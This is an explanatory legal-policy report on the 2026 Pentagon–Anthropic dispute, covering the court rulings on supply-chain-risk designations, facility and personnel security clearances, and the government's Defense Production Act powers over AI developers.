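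Anthropic answered that it could not do this, because a model does not change once it is on the Pentagon's systems and the company cannot reach it there. Anthropic also cannot patch Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test with prompts that imitate real tasks before they approve it. The government later dropped the claim of access during an operation. Michael said in a March 17 declaration that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation, but in his declaration a week later he discussed only the risk from new versions.

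The argument about new versions is better. Anthropic decides during training what Claude will refuse, and the Pentagon can't simply keep an old model while its adversaries adopt new ones. The appeals court noted that the restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In one case from 2025, the ordinary commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

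Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the president, made a general case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He wrote that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer also filed the only outside brief for the government that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists on its docket for the Washington case.

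But this argument applies to every frontier developer, since all of them shape their models through training and none can fully explain what a model will do. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic, which the Pentagon said was partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic therefore argued that the government was punishing it for speaking.

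### The ruling against the Section 3252 designation

Anthropic had to file two suits because only the D.C. Circuit can review a FASCSA designation. The other suit, before Judge Lin, covered the Section 3252 designation and the two social media directives.

On March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued, she issued a preliminary injunction against all three, restoring the situation that existed before the president's post. The Pentagon could still drop Claude by lawful means and did not have to buy anything. The government appealed on April 2 to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

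Lin's final judgment of August 27 rests on several independent grounds. On the First Amendment, she found direct evidence that Anthropic's public statements had been a substantial reason for the measures, because the posts attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology" and Michael's memorandum cited its statements in the press. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without those statements.

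Lin was not persuaded by the government's claim that it wasn't responding to Anthropic's speech. Anthropic's two restrictions had been in place for years while officials praised Claude and gave the company a security clearance. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and the measures came the day after Amodei's public refusal. The government argued that it would hardly have kept negotiating if speech had been the real issue. Lin thought officials meant to punish Anthropic publicly and then quietly make a deal.

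She also found that the designation did not meet the law's definition. Section 3252 covers covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She wrote that an IT vendor does not become an adversary by insisting stubbornly on contract terms. Hegseth had said in standard language that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the file showed that anyone had considered one. The required risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was also the Pentagon's negotiator.

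Lin concluded that the stated reasons looked like a pretext. In the days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act on the ground that Anthropic was essential to national security. Afterwards, officials kept discussing joint work on a new Anthropic model. Neither action is consistent with a real fear that the company would sabotage its software.

On due process, Lin relied partly on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The court held that the company was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before being listed, because the government had shown no particular urgency. Lin saw no principled reason to give an American contractor less protection.

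Lin rejected one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, saying Anthropic had not developed the argument enough. She set aside the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's directive, barred agencies from carrying out the president's order, and refused the government's request for a seven-day delay.

### The ruling for the FASCSA designation

In the Washington case, by contrast, the court left the designation in place while it considered the case. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), issued on April 8 by Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, based this decision on the balance of harms described earlier. The judges did agree to move quickly, and heard argument on May 19, 71 days after Anthropic sued.

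At the argument, Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both are Trump appointees. Henderson, an appointee of the first President Bush, criticized Hegseth's decision.

The judges then asked for more briefs. On June 3, Hegseth refused Anthropic's request to reconsider. The court combined a second petition with the first on June 24 and took further filings until August. It ruled two to one on September 25, in an opinion by Katsas.

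The majority read FASCSA's definition literally. It reasoned that a person can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, so Anthropic's "noble intentions" did not matter. Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models did not help its case either, because the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that are never updated.

The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude, which would involve delay and expense.

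Anthropic objected that the Pentagon had skipped the required notice by asserting urgency in one sentence. The judges answered that any error was harmless because the Pentagon had sent its supporting material on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had rejected the response. The company therefore could not show that an earlier response would have changed the outcome. The majority also rejected the constitutional claim about notice because it accepted that the Pentagon needed to act quickly. This reasoning gives officials little incentive to hear a company's objections before excluding it, as long as they hear them afterward.

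The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. But it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its advocacy.

Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the verbs around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which describe deceptive and subversive acts rather than a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

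The definition supports each side on one point. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law had "an adversary", which suggests that it wanted to cover more than enemies. But it kept the words about sabotage and malice. If "manipulate" covers every deliberate choice that affects how a product works, those words are redundant, and any company that releases a software update meets much of the definition. The remaining limits would be the findings about necessity and less intrusive measures, and the majority gave Hegseth broad discretion on both.

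### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different government actions under different laws. The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252, whose definition is narrower than FASCSA's. It held that her reading did not control the FASCSA case, which Congress had assigned to the D.C. Circuit alone. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and what contractors supply to it. Civilian agencies may still buy from Anthropic, and defense contractors may deal with it in their other business.

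The two rulings are much harder to reconcile on the Constitution. The same officials acted in the same week and relied on much the same reasons, yet one court found retaliation and the other found a contract dispute. This may be partly because the courts reviewed different actions. Lin was judging a government-wide ban and a boycott, which are strange responses from a customer that only wants different terms. The Washington judges were reviewing a single exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which looks more like a customer's decision.

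The government told Lin it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. Her judgment treated this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by accepting the Pentagon's terms. If she was right, the refused term cannot be the whole reason for the measures, which complicates the Washington court's explanation.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that an American company now gets less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organizations, which the same court has held are entitled to notice, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's findings on speech.

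As of November 20, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published that day, argued that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts grant few rehearing requests. Even if the court grants this one, the designation will stay in force during the rehearing unless the judges also suspend it.

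### Exclusion against the four tests

Exclusion takes effect quickly. Agencies cut off Claude within hours of a social media post, and the formal process took two business days. Removal takes longer, and the Pentagon had not finished it when the 180-day period ended.

The cost to Anthropic depends on which measures survive. Its estimate of "multiple billions" was based on losing both the federal agencies and the defense contractors. The FASCSA designation alone costs it sales to the Pentagon and to contractors for their Pentagon work, so the estimate is too high for what remains in force. The label could still put off cautious customers outside defense, as it did in March.

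A court can undo an exclusion, but how soon depends heavily on which law officials use. Lin blocked the Section 3252 designation within weeks, while the FASCSA designation has been in force since March. A secretary who wants to exclude an American company now has a good reason to use FASCSA and assert urgency. Even if Anthropic won completely in court, it would gain only the right to compete for Pentagon work, because the department could keep choosing other suppliers.

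Hegseth's ban on commercial activity might have stopped a training run, which neither designation can do. Anthropic trains its models on chips and data centers supplied by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of which also sell to the military. Taken literally, the ban forbade all four to do business with Anthropic. If they had obeyed, Anthropic would have lost most of its computing power and could not have replaced it for months, perhaps years.

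The government conceded in court that no statute supported the ban, but its lawyer would not agree to an order blocking it and said the department would "take action as needed". Lin explained that the ban could still work because the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors. It could quietly stop giving work to any company that kept dealing with Anthropic, and the company would have to guess why.

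Contractors would probably have responded unevenly. A mid-sized defense firm that uses Claude to write software can switch to another model cheaply, so Anthropic would have lost many of these customers first. The cloud companies could afford to sue and had far more to lose by obeying, since Anthropic spends billions of dollars on computing and Amazon and Google own stakes in it. Contractors began looking for ways to drop Claude during the 27 days the ban was in force before Lin blocked it.

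## Security clearances for companies and their staff

The Pentagon could also have ended Anthropic's classified work by withdrawing its facility clearance, the approval a company needs for such work.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2023), which vets contractors for the Pentagon, describes a facility clearance as an administrative determination. Despite the name, it applies to a company, not a building. The government clears individuals separately and also authorizes cloud services.

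| Approval | What it covers | How the government ends it | What stops at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facility clearance | A company | Invalidation, revocation or administrative termination | New classified awards (invalidation) or all classified work (revocation and termination) |
| Personnel clearance | One person | Suspension or revocation | That person's access to anything classified |
| Cloud authorization | A service in a particular computing environment | The authorizing agency suspends or revokes it | Approved use of the service for that grade of data |

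FedRAMP, a government-wide security review, is the main cloud authorization for civilian agencies. The Pentagon adds its own grades, called Impact Levels. In June 2025 the government authorized Claude for FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5, the top grades for unclassified information. Level 6 covers data up to Secret, and Level 7 covers more restricted data, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). None of these grades entitles a developer's employees to see classified documents.

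### How a company gets cleared

The industrial security rules, in part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, do not let a company apply for its own clearance. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company for particular work that requires classified information. A developer therefore cannot get cleared in advance as a precaution. The rules also forbid a contractor to request employee clearances in order to build up "a cache" of them.

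After accepting a sponsor's request, DCSA checks the company against a list of requirements. According to a DCSA briefing (2025), these include having a record of lawful conduct and being located in the United States. The company must also "not pose an unacceptable risk to national security interests", and DCSA judges whether it does.

The senior manager accountable for a company's operations, its facility security officer and the head of its insider threat program must each hold a clearance at the same level as the company's. The board can formally exclude other directors and executives from classified information, so a founder who cannot get a clearance need not block the application.

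Much of the delay comes from paperwork. DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete, according to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a post on a recruitment site for cleared workers. The agency publishes no standard processing time.

Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months. Judge Lin did not say who sponsored the company, but the rules would have allowed either an agency or a cleared partner such as Palantir to do it. A model can reach a classified network through a host's approvals, even if its developer is not cleared. In November 2024 Palantir made Claude available on a system approved for Secret data. By June 2025 Claude Gov could run in Top Secret environments, according to a source quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). The developer's clearance matters when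 its engineers need to work beside classified users or examine a failure that involves classified material.

### Foreign investors

DCSA also reviews whether foreigners own, control or influence the company. Each applicant fills in a form about its foreign ties and files it again when those ties change significantly. The agency weighs the size of a foreign stake, whether a foreign government is behind it, and the company's record of complying with American law.

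The remedy depends on how much power the investor has:

- If the investor cannot choose a director, a board resolution may be enough. The board names the shareholder and certifies every year that it has no access to classified information.
- If the investor is entitled to a board seat but does not control the company, the company may need a security control agreement and a cleared American as an outside director.
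- If the investor controls the company, it may have to give up its majority on the board or hand its voting rights to cleared Americans.

Most of the frontier developers still raising capital have Gulf sovereign investors, which brings them into this review. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI. The mildest remedy might be enough for these minority stakes. But DCSA can also ask a company to change its foreign loan agreements or reduce its foreign income, which could matter to a developer that borrows from Gulf lenders or sells heavily to Gulf governments.

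Officials have recurring leverage because a developer that raises money every few months has to report significant changes each time, and DCSA may invalidate its clearance until the two sides agree on safeguards. An official who wanted to press the company could keep finding its proposals inadequate. This is possible under the rules, but there is no public evidence that anyone has done it to a frontier developer.

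The review also affects companies that have never had a dispute with the government. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's guide for start-ups, suggests that a company planning to seek a clearance may wish to limit its foreign investors from the start. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a separate body, can block some investments. DCSA cannot, but it can make a company choose between an investor and its classified work.

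### How a clearance ends

Invalidation is the mildest way to end a facility clearance. The company cannot bid for or win new classified contracts, but it may continue existing ones if the customer agrees. DCSA can revoke the clearance of a company that cannot or will not protect classified information or follow the security rules. It can also terminate a clearance administratively when the company no longer needs access. After a revocation or termination, the company must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed.

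The paragraphs of part 117 on these steps do not set a notice period or describe a hearing. A company can dispute a finding about foreign ownership only through the agency's own appeal channels.

The Pentagon could have used either of two grounds to terminate Anthropic's clearance in 2026. Michael's memorandum had already called the company an "unacceptable national security threat", which closely matches the requirement about unacceptable risk. Alternatively, without accusing Anthropic of anything, the Pentagon could have cancelled its classified work and then terminated the clearance because the company no longer needed it.

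An individual can lose access to classified information even faster, because the employer must deny it as soon as the government suspends the person's clearance. If that person is one of the three officials who must be cleared, the company has to replace them or risk its own clearance. The government can therefore put pressure on a whole company by acting against its senior manager or security officer.

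Contractors' employees generally get a hearing over their clearances, largely because of William Greene, an aircraft engineer and executive whose employer dismissed him in 1953 after the Navy withdrew his clearance. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court held that nobody had clearly authorized the Pentagon to revoke his clearance without letting him confront the witnesses against him. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an order that generally gives contractors' employees written reasons and a hearing. But the suspension comes before the hearing, and the employee usually cannot do classified work while waiting.

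### Why judges rarely intervene

The leading case on clearances is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a laborer at a submarine repair facility in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance, mainly because of his criminal record, and then fired him because the job required one. He appealed to the board that reviews federal dismissals. The Supreme Court held that the board could check whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but could not decide whether the denial was justified.

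The justices reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about what someone might do, one that outsiders are poorly placed to review. Officials may grant access only when it is "clearly consistent" with national security, so they resolve doubts against the applicant. The Court also relied on the president's constitutional role as commander in chief.

*Egan* concerned one worker and a statute about dismissals, so it did not settle whether a judge can hear a claim that officials withdrew a clearance for an unconstitutional reason. Months later, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly barred them. But in *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit refused to review a former FBI agent's constitutional claims over the loss of his clearance.

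### The orders against law firms

In March and April 2025, President Trump signed orders against four law firms whose clients or lawyers he objected to: Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. The orders sought to suspend the firms' lawyers' security clearances, restrict their access to federal buildings, and make government contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*.

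All four firms sued and won in the district court in Washington. Judge Loren AliKhan held that the Susman Godfrey order was illegal retaliation, and three other judges ruled essentially the same way and permanently blocked the other orders, as The Texas Lawbook reported. In the Perkins Coie case, Judge Beryl Howell distinguished *Egan*. She found that nobody had made a prediction about any particular lawyer, because the president had suspended the whole firm's clearances based on where people worked.

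The government appealed, told the D.C. Circuit in March 2026 that it would drop the appeals, and then reversed itself. At the argument on May 14, its lawyer said that courts could not review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, whatever the reason, even race or religion (Foretek 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). Judge Rao, who also sat on the panel in Anthropic's case, questioned whether precedent left the court any room to resolve the clearance dispute. A lawyer following the case said the clearance provisions were one of the government's best chances of winning something back (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*).

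Howell's reasoning would help an AI company most if officials acted as openly as they did against the law firms. An order suspending the clearance of everyone at a developer, accompanied by a post attacking its ideology, would look much like the Perkins Coie order. But a DCSA letter invalidating one company's clearance over a new foreign investor would look like the kind of individual judgment that *Egan* protects. A commentary in Just Security makes a similar distinction in Anthropic's case: judges have strong reasons to defer to an operational judgment about Claude, but a punishment for public advocacy is different. It is hard to prove which of the two a short official letter represents.

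### Chris Krebs and SentinelOne

On April 9, 2025, the same day as the Susman Godfrey order, Trump signed a memorandum against Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had contradicted Trump's claims about fraud in the 2020 election. It revoked Krebs's clearance and, pending a review, suspended the clearances of people at organizations associated with him, including SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where he was then an executive.

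SentinelOne said that it would cooperate, that fewer than 10 of its employees held clearances, and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned within a week, saying he needed to contest the matter outside the company.

The SentinelOne case is a closer precedent for AI developers than the law firm cases. The president did not accuse SentinelOne's other employees of anything, and the direct business loss was tiny, but the company lost a senior executive within days, without the government ordering it to dismiss him. A frontier developer that employs a prominent critic of the administration could face similar pressure.

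### Which developers hold clearances

Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies are cleared, partly because the rules forbid companies to use their clearances in advertising. Anthropic's clearance is publicly known because it became evidence in court. Google and SpaceX almost certainly hold clearances too. In 2022 Google won a place on the Pentagon's main cloud contract, which covers work at every classification level, and SpaceX has launched classified satellites for years. These launches don't show that every employee of the former xAI works in the cleared part of SpaceX.

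OpenAI very probably has a company security clearance, since it promised that cleared employees would be involved in the Pentagon's classified use of its models. The evidence is weakest for Meta. It has offered its Llama models to defense partners, but those partners can run the models without Meta's staff.

Anthropic's clearance appears to have survived 2026, though the evidence is indirect. Lin's detailed August account of the government's measures mentions no revocation. According to news reports she cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April, which may have preserved a need for cleared staff. Anthropic also advertised for someone to manage employees' clearances and stand in for the facility security officer. The advertisement is undated but uses "DoW" for the Pentagon, so it dates from September 2025 or later.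 The clearance could still have been invalidated without either side announcing it.

### Speed, cost, reach and review

A suspension takes effect the day the employer learns of it, but replacing a lost facility clearance can take more than a year. This delay makes the threat of suspension more serious than the contracts at stake would suggest. A court might order officials to lift a suspension that they openly imposed as punishment, but it is unlikely to review an ordinary security judgment. A company therefore has less chance of relief from a suspension than from an exclusion from procurement.

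Losing classified work, like losing other defense contracts, would cost a frontier developer little. But OpenAI also counts its cleared employees among the safeguards in its Pentagon contract, and the government could remove that safeguard by suspending their clearances. OpenAI would then lose some of its ability to see how the military uses its models, though the military might still have access to them.

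Nobody needs a clearance to train a commercial model on a company's own chips, and many of the researchers who do so are foreign citizens, who can get only limited access to classified information in rare cases. Losing clearances could still hamper safety work. Since 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration has worked with Anthropic to test whether Claude could reveal dangerous nuclear information, and some of that testing took place in a Top Secret environment. Intelligence agencies can also warn cleared staff about foreign attempts to steal model weights. A developer without this testing and these warnings could continue training, but it would know less about the model's dangers and the people trying to steal it. The government could use clearances to restrict training itself only if it required them for work on the most capable models, or if a developer came to rely on cleared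 staff to secure the data centers where it trains those models.

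## The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president place orders with companies that do not want the government as a customer. A developer that does less government work is less exposed to cancelled contracts and lost clearances, but it is still subject to the Act. Congress passed the Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, to direct metals and factory time to the military.

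### What remains of the 1950 law

Congress let four of the Act's seven original titles expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. One of them let the government requisition property, so a president cannot use the Act today to seize a developer's data centers or model weights.

Title I contains the act's compulsory powers, which are priorities and allocations. Under the priority power, an agency attaches a rating to a contract. The supplier must accept this "rated order" and fill it before any unrated orders, including earlier ones. It then passes the rating on to its own suppliers. The allocation power, set out in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the president decide who gets particular goods, services or facilities, and attach whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. The Pentagon uses ratings routinely, but allocation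 has been rare since the 1950s.

Under Title III, the government can lend to companies, guarantee their loans or commit to buying their products so that they expand production. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA work since fiscal 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and most recent projects have involved medical supplies, munitions, minerals and energy. A company can decline the money, so Title III gives officials little to threaten a developer with.

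Title VII contains the general provisions. Section 705 lets the government demand information, and section 707 protects companies from liability for damages when they obey an order.

The penalties are modest. Anyone who willfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both, under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section, and section 705 sets the same limits. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a judge to order compliance.

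Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times. Those provisions lapsed on September 30, 2025. Congress revived them in November until January 30, 2026, and a defense bill in December extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law signed on September 2 then moved the date to December 11, 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026).

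During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts but can arguably still place orders under existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* (2025). The liability shield does not expire. Prosecutors could still charge a company for disobeying an order before the lapse, so it would not be safe for a company to ignore an order and wait for the Act to lapse.

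A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 and confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August. The limit would constrain presidents less than it seems, because they can declare national emergencies themselves and often do.

### The 2023 reporting rule

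The government first used the Act on AI developers to demand information. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. No publicly known model had used that much computation at the time. The reports had to cover training plans, protection of model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Companies also had to report any very large computing clusters they owned.

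The order relied on section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It lets the president obtain the reports, records and sworn testimony he considers necessary to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. Officials must first define the purpose of an inquiry and establish that no responsible agency already has adequate data. If a company ignores a subpoena, the government must ask a district court to enforce it.

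Critics argued that Congress had intended section 705 for surveys of industrial capacity, not continuing oversight of a technology. No court settled the question. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not completed the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

The reporting requirement gave officials advance notice of training runs, which they would need before using any power to stop one, but it did not itself let them stop a run. A president could revive the requirement with a new order.

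### The threat to Anthropic

According to the undisputed account in the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February 24, 2026 meeting and said nothing about the model being unsafe or compromised. He then warned that, instead of excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon might use the DPA to designate it as essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. People quoted that day in Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) said officials meant to use the software "even if the company didn't agree".

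By the deadline three days later, the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favor of the supply chain designation, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Officials did not explain why. The designation required nothing further from Anthropic. A DPA order would have tied the Pentagon to a supplier it no longer trusted and probably led to a lawsuit over powers that few courts have examined.

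### Can an order change the product?

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argued that the government's power under the Act depends on what it demands. If the Pentagon only wanted priority access to the ordinary version of Claude, the law would clearly support it. But Anthropic was already willing to sell it Claude. The dispute was about two other possible demands, Claude without the contractual restrictions and a Claude retrained to refuse less.

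Commerce's rules let a supplier reject a rated order if it is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale". Both exceptions apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department could remove them.

On the first demand, the government would argue that Claude without the restrictions is the same model with the same weights, sold on different terms. Anthropic would argue that the restrictions are part of the service, and that nobody can buy Claude without them. If the priority power did not cover this demand, officials could turn to the allocation power and its language about "conditions".

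The court record contains evidence for each side. Anthropic had relaxed many of its rules for the Pentagon's partners, which suggests that its terms are negotiable. But it had never relaxed the two restrictions in dispute, which makes them look like established terms. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government.

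The second demand is harder to defend. James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security believe they can force companies to accept orders for products the companies do not normally make. Baker disagrees, because Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly and did not. Rozenshtein adds that the Supreme Court has recently been skeptical of presidents who find vast powers in ambiguous statutes, as when it struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs.

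The Act's text gives the government some support, because its definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item and officials could describe retraining that way. The government would also be in a stronger position than the FBI was in 2015 and 2016, when it tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, because the DPA expressly grants a power to compel. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which fills procedural gaps, and a magistrate judge in New York refused one of its requests because Congress had chosen not to grant that power.

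Anthropic could add a First Amendment defense. If its decisions about what Claude should refuse are editorial choices, an order to reverse them would compel the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court recognized in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far this protection extends.

Forced retraining also faces a practical obstacle. Title I excludes "contracts of employment", so an order could bind Anthropic without compelling any particular researcher to do the work. Some researchers would probably resign, and the Pentagon would then be relying on a model built by people who did not want to build it. Officials later cited a similar risk, that of a tampered model, as their reason for excluding the company.

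An order that only removed the contractual restrictions would be easier to carry out, because Anthropic could not see or block the military's use of Claude anyway. Its main effect would be to help legally protect Palantir and the cloud companies hosting Claude, under section 707, if they broke the terms they had agreed to with Anthropic to obey the order. Claude would still refuse what it had been trained to refuse.

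### Essential and dangerous at once

Critics also objected that the two threats contradicted each other. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called them directly at odds, and Rozenshtein found it hard to see how a technology could be a "supply chain risk" and also so vital that the government must compel access to it. Judge Lin later relied on the same inconsistency.

The two measures are logically compatible. An army can depend on a supplier it distrusts, which is a good reason to compel deliveries now while looking for a replacement. Title I does not require the president to find a supplier trustworthy. But Hegseth offered the measures as alternatives, to be chosen by which would work, and based neither on an assessment of the model. The apparent contradiction is therefore strong evidence of motive, but it would be a much weaker defense against an actual DPA order.

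### Could the Act stop a training run?

Hegseth wanted to use the Act to make a company supply more. Someone who wanted to slow AI development would instead have to use it to keep a company from using computers.

The priority power is poorly suited to displacing a particular training run. A rated order for computing time would oblige a cloud company to serve the government first, but the company would have to rearrange its schedule only if it couldn't otherwise meet the delivery date. It could use spare capacity or displace a different customer. The government would also have to pay for the computing, and an agency would have to justify it as a defense need. Suppose, hypothetically, that a run needs 100,000 chips for 60 days and each chip rents for $2.50 an hour. Renting the same chips would cost $6 million a day, or $360 million in total.

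A developer that trains models in its own data center has another defense. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a supplier may reject a rated order for something it provides only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders, but only up to a limit based on those sales. Google, which rents out computing, would have less protection than a company that uses all its chips itself.

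The allocation power fits better, because it can reassign a resource directly. The government would have to take several steps:

1. A department head determines in writing that a program, such as military AI, promotes the national defense.
2. Commerce concludes that rated orders are not enough, either because supply is too short or because they would cause "severe and prolonged disruption", the test in the eCFR's *Allocation Actions*.
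3. If the order would control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the Commerce secretary finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The secretary must also find that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without dislocating the market enough to cause appreciable hardship. The president approves the finding.
4. Commerce sends the order to the company that holds the resource.

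The third step, the scarcity finding, may not apply to cloud computing. The Congressional Research Service describes the finding as a condition for any use of Title I. But the statute's finding requirement mentions only a "material", while the allocation power also covers services and facilities. Officials could therefore argue that they need no finding to allocate one company's cloud capacity. A cautious administration would make one anyway. Trump made one for ventilators and protective equipment in March 2020, and his order treated related services as part of the same power.

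Chips would easily qualify as scarce, but it would be harder to show that the government needs them, because the Act exists to move scarce goods toward defense, while an official trying to stop a dangerous training run wants the chips to sit idle. A court might see an order to idle them as a safety regulation that Congress never passed.

The government would have a serious reply. The Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, and officials could argue that the new model would threaten that infrastructure, for example by making cyberattacks much easier. Commerce's rules also provide for a "directive", an allocation order that can require a company to stop producing something or prohibit it from using particular facilities. But the same rules require allocation orders to be distributed equitably among suppliers and prohibit them from making anyone give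 up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. An order aimed at one developer would be hard to defend under those requirements. An order limiting every developer's largest training runs would be easier to defend as fair but would look more like new legislation.

The effect would also depend on which resource the government redirected.

| Resource | Who would issue and receive the order | Main weakness |
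| --- | --- | --- |
| New chips | Commerce, to the chip supplier | Does nothing about a run on chips already installed |
| Rented cloud capacity | Commerce, to the cloud host | The government must show a defense need for the capacity |
| A developer's own data center | Commerce, to the developer | The developer can refuse and make the government go to court |
| Electricity | Energy Department, to the utility | Affects everything else at the site, and some sites generate their own power |

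### What a cloud host would do

A cloud host would probably obey an allocation order. Under the eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*, it must accept and comply with the order, and may not charge more or impose worse terms because of it. A host that cannot comply fully must immediately tell the Commerce Department and explain why, and comply as far as it can in the meantime. It could not use that procedure to stall for a favored customer.

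The host would also face little risk of having to pay damages to the developer it cut off. Under the U.S. Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations*, nobody is liable for damages resulting "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court applied this protection to informal pressure. The manufacturer had delivered airliners late during the Vietnam War because officials had pressed it to put military work first, often without formal orders. The court overturned a jury's award to the airline. A cloud company that cut off a developer after an informal request, such as a phone call from an official, might be able to use the same defense.

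Amazon and Google would be more reluctant to cut off Anthropic because they own stakes in it. They could ask Commerce for an exception or sue, but they would have to comply in the meantime unless they got interim relief.

Baker found that the government had barely used the Act's allocation power since the Korean War. The closest recent case is from April 2020, when FEMA required companies to get its approval before exporting certain masks and gloves. That order limited what companies could do with their own goods because the country urgently needed them. No administration has allocated computing capacity or used the Act to keep a resource out of use because of what a company might make with it.

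### How the Act does on the four tests

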